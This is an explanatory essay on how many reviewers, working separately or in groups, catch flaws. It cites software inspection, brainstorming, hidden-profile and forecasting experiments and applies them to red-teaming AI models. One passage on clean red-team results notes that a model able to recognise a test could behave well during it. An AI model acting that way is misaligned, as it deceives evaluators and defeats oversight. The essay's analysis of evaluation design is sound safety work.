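Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws. If the second reviewer also found about half of all the other flaws, then 15 is about half of the total, and there are about 30 flaws (20 × 15 / 10). The merged list contains 25, so about five remain unfound.

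The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With an overlap of eight, the estimated total would be 37 or 38 flaws, with 10 or 11 still undiscovered. With an overlap of 12, only two would be undiscovered. Somebody also has to remove false alarms and decide when two differently worded reports describe the same flaw.

Correlated errors create a more serious problem. If the same flaws are easy for both reviewers, their lists overlap more than they would if the errors were independent, and the estimate is too low. With 100 flaws, half easy and half hard as before, each reviewer finds about 50, and 34 appear on both lists. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 flaws. Since the merged list contains 66, the developer would conclude that about eight remain, when 34 actually do.

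Complementary methods have the opposite effect. With methods A and B from the earlier example, each reviewer again finds about 50 of the 100 flaws, but only 16 appear on both lists. The formula now gives 156 flaws, so the developer would expect to find about 72 more when only 16 remain. The developer can't tell from the overlap alone which error is present. For reviewers with similar training and methods, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum. It can give a developer reason to keep looking, but a low estimate is weak evidence that the search is complete.

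A pooled review produces a single list, so it can't provide this estimate unless its members write down their own findings before they talk. In a divided review, the lists are designed not to overlap, so the formula would divide by zero.

### What reviewers gain and lose by talking

All these calculations assume that a single reviewer can recognise a flaw. But some hazards can be recognised only by combining two facts. One reviewer may notice that an AI model can write to a certain file, which seems harmless. Another may notice that a different program runs whatever that file contains, which also seems harmless if only trusted staff can write to it. Together, the two facts mean that the model can run any program.

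Suppose recognizing a hazard requires two facts, and each of three reviewers notices each fact with probability 0.3, independently. One reviewer notices both facts with probability 9%, so the chance that at least one of three separate reviewers does is about 25%. In a group that shares everything, different reviewers can notice the two facts. Each fact has a 66% chance of being noticed by someone, and the chance that both are is 43%. Pooling therefore has a large advantage, which grows in relative terms when a hazard depends on three or four facts.

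The 43% figure depends on members mentioning facts that seem unimportant and on somebody seeing the connection. To test whether groups do this, psychologists run hidden-profile experiments, in which each member gets a different part of the evidence. Separate reviewers could achieve the same result if they recorded what they observed as well as what worried them, and someone read all the reports together. But a list of every harmless-looking observation would be very long, whereas in conversation a colleague can ask about the one that matters.

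Talking also lets reviewers copy one another. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a suspicious behaviour is a real flaw, and each would be right 70% of the time alone. If they vote separately, the majority is right 78% of the time. If the other two follow whoever speaks first, the group is right only 70% of the time. Their unanimous vote would also mislead a reader who took the three votes as independent. Starting from even odds, that reader would be 93% confident in a verdict that has only a 70% chance of being right.

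Copying can be reasonable, not just lazy or fearful. If two colleagues have already said that a behaviour is harmless, and the third reviewer's evidence is no better than theirs, it makes sense for the third to defer to them. But a fourth reviewer then hears three opinions based on only two people's evidence. Economists call this an information cascade. It is prevented when reviewers write down their judgements before hearing anyone else's.

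Reviewers may also do less work because they expect others to do it. Suppose each would miss a flaw 50% of the time if solely responsible, but 80% of the time when they know that two colleagues are also looking. Even if their misses are independent, a flaw gets past all three 51% of the time, slightly more often than it would get past one reviewer with sole responsibility. Separate reviewers can also do less work for the same reason if they know about one another.

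### What several clean reports prove

A review that finds nothing is the hardest case for any arrangement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change a reader's mind. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of prompts, the chance that it gives none across n independent prompts is (1−p)^n. AdvBench, a widely used set of test prompts, contains 520. A model that gives harmful answers to one in 1,000 prompts would pass a test of that size 59% of the time. With 95% confidence, a clean result establishes only that the harm rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

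If three teams each tried 520 new prompts, that limit would fall to about 0.19%. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts would still pass all three tests 21% of the time. One that misbehaves once in 10,000 would pass 86% of the time, so three clean reports are little evidence against harms that rare.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent. If the teams use the same prompts, the extra reports add little. Test designers often write many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the rest. Kaur corrects for this by applying the formula for effective votes to prompts. If the prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. Even with this correction, the limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with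 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts differed measurably from ordinary use. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

Trials are harder to count when the testers are skilled humans. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. That trial may still provide strong evidence, depending on how much more often the campaign produces a harmful output from a dangerous model than from an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustration, the rates are 90% and 10%. A reader who began with even odds should put the probability of danger at 10% after a single report of no harmful output. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the same report lowers the probability only to 40%, because the testers would nearly always get a harmful output from either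 kind of model.

To learn the success rate against dangerous models, evaluators have to run the campaign on a model already known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. The measured rate may also be too optimistic. If the model under review can recognise a test and behave well during it, every team may get a clean result for the same reason, and separating the teams will not help.

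Eckhardt and Lee's correction applies to clean reports as well. Suppose an acceptable model always passes and each team catches a dangerous one half the time. If the odds of danger start out even, three independent clean reports would lower the probability of danger to 11%. If half the possible dangers are easy to catch and half are hard, with the same miss rates as before, the probability falls only to 21%.

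It is therefore risky to multiply the reviewers' miss rates and present the product as the chance that a catastrophe got past them all. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made this objection to claims about systems in which several programs vote on the output. If three programs each run once a second and fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing within an hour. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Engineers can't settle the matter by testing either, because they would have to run the programs for far longer than is practical to confirm that joint failures are rare enough.

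## Experiments on finding faults in software

Software engineers have inspected one another's work under fixed rules since the 1970s. Faults in a program are easier to count than the dangers of a new technology, so researchers have been able to test whether inspectors find more faults working alone or together.

Most of the rules for software inspections go back to a procedure that Michael Fagan of IBM published in 1976. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes it. A team of about four people receives a document, such as a list of requirements, a design or a piece of code. Each member reads it alone, and then the team meets for no more than two hours. One member paraphrases the document aloud, the others interrupt when they notice a fault, and a moderator discourages them from discussing how to fix it. Afterwards the document's author deals with every fault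 the team listed. A Fagan inspection is thus a separate reading followed by a pooled review. Fagan included the meeting because he assumed a group would find faults that its members would miss alone.

Lawrence Votta, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, asked developers of the company's 5ESS telephone switch what made inspections effective, and 79% mentioned synergy between reviewers. But inspections can delay a release. A typical 5ESS release required about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people. Porter and colleagues estimate that inspections lengthened the schedule for one release from 60 weeks to 70, partly because so many people had to find a time to meet.

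### Meeting gains and meeting losses

A **meeting gain** is a fault first found at the meeting. A **meeting loss** is a fault that a reviewer found alone but that the team's list omits, perhaps because the others talked him out of it or because he never brought it up. Suppose three reviewers find 20 different faults between them before the meeting. At the meeting they find two more but leave out three of the original 20, so the final list has 19. Meeting gains make up about 11% of that list, but the developer learns of one fault fewer than if the three original lists had simply been merged.

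In 1993 Votta studied a set of design inspections at AT&T and found that the meetings added, on average, about 5% of the recorded faults. Reviewers had already found the rest before they met. Reports differ on how many inspections he studied, even in papers he co-wrote. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues) gives 20, while *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Toman and colleagues) gives 50. The 1995 review plots the result of each inspection separately and shows 13. The safest figure is 13, because only those inspections have individual results, and it is a small sample.

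Others reported much larger gains. Watts Humphrey, who wrote a textbook on managing software projects, held that in a well-run inspection reviewers find three-quarters of the errors while preparing, which leaves about 25% for the meeting. Porter, Votta and their colleagues found an average gain of 33% in code inspections on another AT&T project, though many meetings produced no gain and some produced gains as high as 80%.

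McCarthy and colleagues looked for an explanation and noticed that high gains were associated with particular developers, whichever team they were on. These developers read the code beforehand only to become familiar with it, and searched for faults in the meeting. Other reviewers searched while reading alone and used the meeting to report what they had found. A reviewer who hasn't searched beforehand will naturally find a lot in the meeting, but this doesn't show that the meeting helped.

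The researchers also reviewed their notes on the code inspections. In the 40% of inspections with good enough notes, only 30% of the gains came during or just after a visible group discussion. If that share held across all the inspections, discussion would account for about a tenth of all recorded faults. They acknowledged that the measure is crude, because a remark early in a meeting can help somebody find a fault an hour later. But it suggested that many gains came simply from looking at the document a second time, which reviewers can also do alone.

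### Inspections with and without a meeting

In the spring of 1995, McCarthy and her colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of meeting from that of inspecting a document a second time. They recruited 21 graduate students at the University of Maryland, more than half of whom had worked in industry for at least two years, and divided them into seven teams of three. The teams inspected two requirements documents, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers had found 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second, all of which were either in the original text or introduced accidentally when the researchers adapted it.

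Each inspection had two sessions of up to two and a half hours. In the first method, the students read the document alone without taking notes, then met to search for faults. In the second, they searched alone, listed the faults they found, then met to combine their lists and look for more. In the third, they searched alone twice and never met, and the researchers merged their lists. The third method is a separate review with merged findings. All three methods gave each reviewer the same amount of time, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

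The students who never met found 46% of the known faults on average. Those who searched alone before meeting found 23%, and those who left the search for the meeting found 19%. These averages exaggerate the difference, however. One team dropped out, leaving 13 inspections, and the methods were unevenly spread over the two documents. Four of the five inspections without a meeting were of the water-level document, where every method did better. Four of the five in which students left the search for the meeting were of the cruise-control document. Comparing the methods on each document separately gives a fairer picture:

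| Method | Faults found, water-level document | Faults found, cruise-control document |
|---|---|---|
| Read alone, then search in a meeting | 38% (1 team) | 15% (4 teams) |
| Search alone, then meet | 29% (1 team) | 23% (2 teams) |
| Search alone twice, no meeting | 47% (4 teams) | 42% (1 team) |

Searching alone twice still comes first on both documents, but several of these figures come from a single team. The four teams that used this method on the water-level document found from 29% to 62% of the faults, so a figure from one team could easily be unusually high or low. McCarthy and her colleagues said they needed more data before drawing definite conclusions.

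Porter later repeated the comparison with 27 professional developers. *What Makes Inspections Work?*, by Porter and Votta, reports the combined results. Inspections without a meeting again found more faults, because people working alone in the second session found more new faults than people in a meeting. The paper does not give separate figures for the professionals, so it is unclear how large the advantage is among experienced people.

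Porter and Votta also found no evidence that meetings were better at catching particular faults. This does not necessarily contradict the calculation that a group has a large advantage when a hazard depends on two facts that different people noticed, because every student had the whole document and could, in principle, notice both facts. Pooling should help more when reviewers have different information, which these experiments did not test. For example, one team might have studied an AI model's training data while another has only talked to the model.

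McCarthy and her colleagues compared the methods only by the real faults they found. This favours merged lists, which keep everything that anybody wrote down, including mistakes. A meeting lowers a team's score if it drops a real fault but gets no credit for dropping a false one, even though removing mistakes may be one of the main benefits of meeting. The loss of real faults in meetings was too small to explain the result, at about 5% in the method where the researchers could measure it.

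*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) compared a review method that used meetings with one that did not, and measured false alarms as well as faults found. The participants, in 24 groups of three, used a computer system for reviewing software. The method with meetings cost significantly more and did not find significantly more faults, but it was significantly better at reducing false alarms, and the participants preferred it. The two methods may still differ in how many faults they find, because a small difference could go undetected with only 24 groups.

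Porter and Johnson ran their experiments independently, then re-analysed both sets of data in a common framework. *Assessing Software Review Meetings* reports many striking similarities between the results. Land reached much the same conclusion in *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles*. Groups did better than the average individual, but not better than the merged lists of their members, and they filtered out false alarms.

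This filtering is more worthwhile when a finding is hard to check in other ways. Three teams need not debate a prompt that the developer can run again. But if a team reports that an AI model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, a direct check might take months in a laboratory. An afternoon's discussion could save that time if it exposed a mistake in the team's reasoning.

Votta proposed replacing the review meeting with "depositions", in which the document's author talks to each reviewer separately. The author can ask what a reviewer meant and point out errors, and the reviewers do not influence one another. He calculated that this would take less effort than a meeting for any team of up to 20 reviewers. In a safety review, however, the author has the most to gain from talking a reviewer out of a finding, so a neutral moderator, whose presence Votta made optional, would be more important.

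Cancelling the meeting also doesn't guarantee that reviewers work independently. Porter and Votta describe a web-based system at Lucent Technologies for reviewing code without a meeting. Each reviewer's findings became visible to the others almost immediately. Early results suggested that inspections finished about 25% sooner with no apparent loss of effectiveness. But a reviewer who can read the others' comments may stop looking where they have already looked, or may repeat their mistakes.

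### Several teams on one document

In 1990 Johnny Martin and Wei-Tek Tsai proposed the **N-fold inspection**, a more expensive method for software that lives or missions depend on. Several teams inspect the same document in parallel, without contact with each other, and one moderator merges their lists of faults. Each team still holds its own meeting, so review is pooled within each team but separate between teams.

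Martin, Tsai and G. Michael Schneider tested the idea by giving a requirements document with 99 planted faults to nine teams of three graduate students. According to the review by Porter and colleagues, the average team found 35% of the faults, and the nine teams together found 78%. No fault appeared on every team's list. The experimenters took this as support for their claim that parallel teams do not duplicate one another's work.

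That conclusion is too strong. Nine teams that each find 35% of 99 faults make about 312 correct reports. These covered only 77 different faults, so about four teams reported each one on average. If every fault had been equally hard to find and the teams' misses had been independent, the nine teams together would have found 98% of the faults and missed about two. They missed about 22, as one would expect if some faults are much harder to find than others.

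The extra teams were still useful because they more than doubled coverage, but they took much longer to find each new fault. The nine teams of students spent 324 hours in total, or 36 hours per team. One team found about one fault per hour, while the other eight added about 43 faults in 288 hours, or nearly seven hours for each new fault. That much extra time might not be worthwhile for a company that sells games, but it probably is for one that makes pacemakers.

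The experiment by Schneider, Martin and Tsai shows how much adding separate teams helps, but not whether separation was the best use of the 324 hours, because it did not give the same hours to one large group or to 27 people working alone. It also relied on planted faults, and experimenters can only plant faults they have thought of. Experiments of this kind therefore don't measure how well people find the unforeseen dangers that a new technology may have. Finding faults also gives reviewers a reason to keep reading, but reviewers of a fairly safe system may search for weeks without finding any.

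### Usability tests of the same product

Rolf Molich, a Danish usability consultant, ran a series of comparisons in which professional teams separately tested the same product for features that confuse its users. In the first, four teams tested a calendar program and reported 141 problems. Of these, 91% appeared in only one team's report, and only one problem appeared in all four. In the second, nine teams tested the email service Hotmail and reported 310 problems, of which 232 (75%) appeared in only one team's report. When 17 teams later evaluated a hotel's website, 60% of the 340 problems they found appeared in only one team's report.

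These teams' findings overlapped much less than those of the students who inspected the requirements document. The students had one text to read, while Molich's teams chose their own tasks and methods on a website too large to cover in the time available. Testing an AI model is more like testing a large website than reading a document, because testers have to decide what to ask the model before they can see how it responds. Two red teams may therefore report different flaws simply because they tried different things.

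Low overlap can make teams look more complementary than they are, though. With planted faults, an experimenter knows that a fault reported by only one team is real. Nobody had a list of Hotmail's real faults, so a problem reported by only one team may be a flaw that the other eight overlooked or a false alarm. Two teams may also describe the same problem so differently that whoever merges the lists counts it twice. False alarms and double counting both lower the measured overlap, and in capture-recapture they would inflate the estimate of how many problems remain.

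Even so, a company that acted only on problems reported by at least two teams would have ignored three-quarters of those reported in Hotmail. It would do better to first check a sample of the problems that only one team reported. If most are real, it should act on the whole list. If most are mistakes, agreement between teams becomes a more useful filter.

### Separately written programs that fail together

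In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people who write programs separately make independent mistakes. They did not study reviewers, but if programmers' mistakes are not independent, it would be unwise to assume that reviewers' mistakes are.

Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 on one million more inputs and recorded every failure.

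The programs were good by ordinary standards. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if programs with these failure rates had failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

Some of the programmers had made the same error. Several, for example, compared the cosines of two angles when the specification asked them to compare the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes give different answers when the comparison has limited precision. When Knight and Leveson later analysed the faults with Susan Brilliant, they found that programs with quite different errors could also fail on the same input, because the input was a difficult special case. Eckhardt and Lee had predicted this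 effect a year before the experiment was published, and researchers have since looked for it in programs written by AI models.

Algirdas Avižienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped develop N-version programming, led its supporters in disputing the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had not followed the discipline the technique requires, and that a better specification, stricter acceptance testing and firmer rules for keeping programmers apart would have removed many of the shared faults.

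In a 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the experiments in Los Angeles had also relied on students, and that their own acceptance test was not weak by comparison. They also said that critics had attacked them for concluding that N-version programming is useless, which they had not done. They had tested whether separately written programs fail independently. When they combined their programs in threes and took the majority's answer, the average trio was much more reliable than the average single program, though less reliable than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

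Critics reasonably objected that one problem given to students at two universities cannot show how often professional programmers make the same mistakes in other work, a limit Knight and Leveson had already acknowledged. But poor separation does not explain the result well, because programs from Virginia failed together with programs from California. And one clear counterexample is enough to show that engineers cannot assume programs fail independently.

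Safety reviewers can also miss the same faults. If three teams all believe that a model that refuses a request in English will refuse it in every language, none of them will test other languages, whatever the rules about contact between teams.

### How much the arrangement matters

Porter, Votta and Victor Basili tested whether teams find more faults when their members are told to look for different kinds. The participants were 48 graduate students and 21 professionals, in teams of three. Some reviewers received no particular method, some received a checklist, and others each received a "scenario", a set of steps for finding one class of fault. Checklists were no better than no method. Teams that used scenarios found more faults, and their members were no worse than the others at noticing faults outside their assigned class. In the experiment with students, the gains and losses from team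 meetings cancelled out.

This review was partly divided, since each team member had a different assignment. But all of them read the whole document, so they could also notice faults outside their assigned class. A developer could similarly ask each red team to concentrate on one kind of misuse and report anything else it comes across.

The AT&T study of code inspections compares separate and pooled teams more directly, with professionals working on a real product. For each new piece of code, the researchers randomly chose whether one, two or four people would review it, whether they would form one team or two, and, if two, whether the author would repair the code before the second team saw it. This allowed a comparison between two separate pairs and one team of four, which use the same number of people. The reviewers were drawn at random from 11 experienced developers.

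In 1995 Porter and colleagues reported that two pairs of reviewers found more faults than one team of four, although two people reviewing separately did no better than one pair. By 1997, after 88 inspections over 18 months, Porter and Votta no longer found a significant effect on fault detection from team size, the number of teams or repairs between inspections. Single reviewers did find fewer faults than pairs, but pairs found as many as teams of four. Waiting for repairs between two inspections doubled the time before the second meeting from about two weeks to four.

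Fault counts from ordinary code also include many issues that would not matter in a safety review. In the AT&T study, about 60% of the issues reviewers recorded at a meeting, on average, had no effect on how the software ran. An arrangement that finds more issues may not find more of the faults that could hurt somebody.

Porter, Siy and colleagues then examined, in *Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, why some inspections found more faults than others. The size and function of the code and the identity of the reviewers together explained 50% of the variation. The structure of the process, meaning the number and size of teams and any repairs made between their inspections, explained only 3%. Structure had no significant effect on the number of faults found, even after the researchers allowed for differences in code and reviewers.

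The 3% applies only to the structures tested in the experiment, which covered one project with 11 reviewers. The experiment did not vary whether reviewers held a meeting, and no team had more than four people, so the figure provides little evidence about a panel of 20 experts or the value of meeting at all. It does suggest that a developer should consider who reviews a system before considering how to organize them. The developer often can't tell in advance which team is the most capable. Hiring three teams makes it more likely that at least one is good, and having them report separately prevents the other two from talking that team out of its findings.

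## Experiments on judgement alone and in groups

Software inspectors look for faults in an existing document. People who review a new technology also have to imagine dangers that nobody has written down and judge how likely they are. Psychologists have studied both tasks since the 1950s, mostly with students and volunteers. Groups usually do worse than people working separately at producing ideas. They are better at estimating, though how well they do depends a great deal on how they exchange their views.

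### Merged lists and brainstorming groups

Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, promoted brainstorming as a way for groups to come up with ideas. He told members to say whatever occurred to them, build on one another's suggestions and hold back criticism. Osborn claimed that the average person would think of twice as many ideas in such a group as alone.

Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block tested the claim in 1958. They had people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four, and then merged the lists of four people who had worked alone, counting repeated ideas once. Psychologists call such a set of people a **nominal group**, which corresponds to a separate review with merged findings. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments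 of this kind. Nominal groups did better than real groups in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference.

Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for why people produce fewer ideas in groups than alone. The first was that group members leave the work to others. The researchers asked 48 German schoolboys for ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers, and told some that each boy's ideas would be counted and others that only the total mattered. Boys who expected an individual count produced more, but real groups still produced fewer ideas than nominal groups, which pooled the ideas of boys working alone. Real groups averaged 32 ideas with an individual count and 24 without, while nominal groups averaged 84 and 65.

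The second explanation was fear of criticism. Students who expected judges or fellow students to evaluate their ideas produced fewer, even when they worked alone. But when Diehl and Stroebe varied this fear in real and nominal groups, the difference in the number of ideas between the two hardly changed.

The third was that only one person in a group can speak at a time. Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms, with microphones and lights that showed when somebody else was talking. Sets of four students who could ignore the lights produced 103 ideas on average, about as many as four people working alone without lights (106). Sets whose members had to wait until the others had stopped produced only 46, even though they couldn't hear each other. Real groups around a table produced 56. Each condition had only three sets of students, but the differences were large and agree with the earlier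 experiments.

The real groups talked for only 73% of the session, so lack of time doesn't explain the loss. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can keep only a few ideas in mind while they wait to speak, and so stop developing new ones.

This explanation weakens the result as an argument against pooled review, because three red teams can type their own prompts and share a log of what they try without taking turns. The experiments are evidence against searching for hazards in a meeting, where the students in McCarthy and colleagues' study also found the fewest software faults. They provide much less evidence about whether searchers should be able to read one another's notes.

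The experimenters also counted nearly every idea, so the brainstorming experiments did not measure false alarms. In the schoolboys' experiment, nominal groups' ideas were no better on average, but these groups had more ideas and therefore more good ones. With an individual count, nominal groups had about 13 good ideas and real groups had three. Someone still has to pick out the good ideas, and Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, report that people who choose among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. A developer who shortens a merged list of hazards may have the same preference and so discard the unfamiliar dangers that separate searchers were most useful for finding.

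### Facts that only one member knows

In theory, a group that shares all its information has a large advantage when a hazard depends on two facts that different reviewers have noticed. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups do this. They asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. Taken together, the facts favoured one candidate. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose him.

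Stasser and Titus gave other groups the same facts but divided them among the members, so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths and a rival looked better to most of them. Psychologists call this a **hidden profile**. A group could identify the best candidate only if its members shared what they alone knew, and just 18% of these groups chose him.

Part of the reason is probability. Suppose each member of a group of four mentions any fact he knows with probability 0.3. A fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, but a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. The discussion therefore consists mostly of facts everyone already knew, and repeating them makes them seem more important.

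Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, which reports a hidden-profile experiment on company boards, gives another reason from this research why groups miss the best option: they tend to stick with whatever most members preferred before they talked.

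These studies compare groups with better-informed groups, so they do not show that separate reviewers would do better. Separate reviewers would also fail, because before any discussion only about a quarter of the students with partial information favoured the best candidate, and a majority vote among them would have picked the rival too. *Process gains in group decision making* proposes that researchers use this kind of baseline, averaging the quality of members' decisions before discussion to see what the discussion adds.

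Merging separate reports would help only if they included the underlying facts. Three reports that each gave only a "low risk" rating would not help, even if the three teams together had the decisive facts.

In a 2006 experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members disagreed at the start solved hidden profiles more often than groups that began in agreement, even when none of the disagreeing members favoured the right answer. Disagreement gives people a reason to ask what the others know. A chair can find out whether members disagree by collecting written opinions before a meeting.

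### Seeing other people's estimates

In another line of experiments, people estimate a number, learn what others estimated and estimate again. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students in Zurich and tested them in groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders there had been in Switzerland in 2006, and earned money for accurate answers. They answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average estimate, every member's estimates or nothing.

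After students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together and they became more confident. The group's combined estimate became slightly but not significantly more accurate, mainly when the students saw only the average.

Estimates can converge without improving the combined answer. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true answer is 100, and three people say 60, 90 and 180. Their average is 110. If each then moves halfway towards it, they say 85, 100 and 145. The members' average squared error falls from 2,700 to 750, but the variance falls by the same amount, from 2,600 to 650, so the group's average is still 110. If they moved nine-tenths of the way, they would say 105, 108 and 117. A decision-maker who saw only these three numbers would conclude that the true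 answer was probably above 100.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, thought the Zurich students might have gained more from hearing reasons. They gave American students 16 similar questions and had some of them discuss each one for 90 seconds in a typed chat, in groups of eight to ten. After the chat, the students' own estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who answered twice without discussion did not improve on any question.

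These scores measure the accuracy of individuals, so they need not contradict the Zurich result. In the example above, the individuals also became much more accurate while their average did not change. If a developer will rely on one reviewer's estimate, it helps if that reviewer has heard the others, but a developer that can average the estimates itself already has much of that benefit without any discussion.

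The average itself improves only if the right people change their minds. Suppose the person who said 90 keeps that estimate while the other two move halfway towards 110. The estimates become 85, 90 and 145, and the average falls to about 107. If the other two instead move halfway towards the loudest member, who said 180, the average rises to 145.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that exchanging estimates can make a group's average more or less accurate. They randomly assigned people online to a network in which everyone had the same number of contacts, a network in which one person was connected to all the others, or a control group. In the equal network, people with more accurate estimates tended to revise them less, so the group's average moved closer to the truth. In the network with one central person, the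 average was more likely to get worse. An ordinary meeting may resemble the second network if a senior member speaks first and longest. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses a similar model to explain why some studies favour open discussion and others favour exchanging only numbers. Which method works better depends partly on how evenly the members influence one another.

Whether social influence helps also depends on the initial estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that the network's shape alone cannot predict whether influence helps. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in which the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy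 determine how beneficial influence is.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory tests of an anonymous exchange, in which a group's final accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to answer the question confidently but wrongly. On a tricky question, one that draws confident wrong answers, the people who hold firm are the ones who are mistaken. A safety reviewer usually cannot tell whether a question is tricky until the answer is known. Collins draws a related distinction in *Group deliberation*. A member who finds a provable answer can convince the others by explaining it, but nobody can prove during a meeting that the chance of an accident is 5%.

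Discussion can also make people accept more risk. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* combines 33 articles and finds that groups tend overall to choose riskier options than individuals do, although the findings it combines are mixed. The result concerns choices more than beliefs, so it is more relevant to deciding whether to release a model than to estimating its dangers.

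Joaquín Navajas and colleagues report the strongest result in favour of discussion in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017; final version 2018). More than 5,000 people in a live audience in Buenos Aires wrote down estimates of quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, talked for about a minute and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of original estimates. In a later test, 100 students in groups of five said that sharing arguments had contributed most to reaching agreement.

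A group that reasons together can throw out an absurd estimate, whereas an average includes it. But the groups in Buenos Aires did not hear one another, and Navajas and colleagues combined their answers only afterwards. Review was pooled within each group but separate between groups, as in the N-fold inspections that Martin and Tsai proposed for software. The result supports several small panels more than one large one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises work by Baccini and colleagues, who likewise found that when members share a bias, small groups are more likely than large ones to reach the truth.

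### Teams of forecasters

The questions in these experiments had verifiable answers. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, paid five university groups to compete in a tournament forecasting world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. One group, the Good Judgment Project, compared people who forecast alone with people who forecast in teams.

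*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of a tournament, during which forecasters answered 199 questions. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,600 people to one of three arrangements. Some worked alone, and others worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. The rest worked in teams of up to 25, which shared news and argued about their reasons on a website, though each member still submitted a personal forecast. In the second year, the researchers dropped the second arrangement and limited teams to 15 people. In both years, they also gave some forecasters a short course in probability.

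They scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and two is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. People without the course scored as follows on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

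| Arrangement | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, year 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, but shown others' forecasts, year 1 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In teams, year 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Alone, year 2 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| In teams, year 2 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Across all the forecasters, those who saw others' forecasts did somewhat better than those who worked alone, and team members did better still. Within teams, people who wrote more comments were more accurate, which suggests that sharing reasons and news helped more than sharing numbers. However, team members also received extra instruction in explaining their forecasts and criticising one another's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of contact.

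In the second year, the project put its 60 best forecasters into five teams of 12. These "superforecasters" scored 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last. They updated each forecast far more often than other people. No comparable group of top forecasters worked alone, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the success came from working together.

Like the estimates in the typed chats, these are averages of individual scores. A developer with several reports would want to know whether teams are still more accurate once everyone's forecasts are combined. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, tested this with more than 2,400 people and 261 events. The researchers randomly assigned people to forecast alone, forecast in teams, or trade in a prediction market, where prices serve as forecasts. Market prices were more accurate than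 a simple average of people's forecasts. But team forecasts beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for miscalibration. According to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*, the combined team forecasts were the most accurate of all. The analysis excluded superforecasters, so they do not explain the result, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

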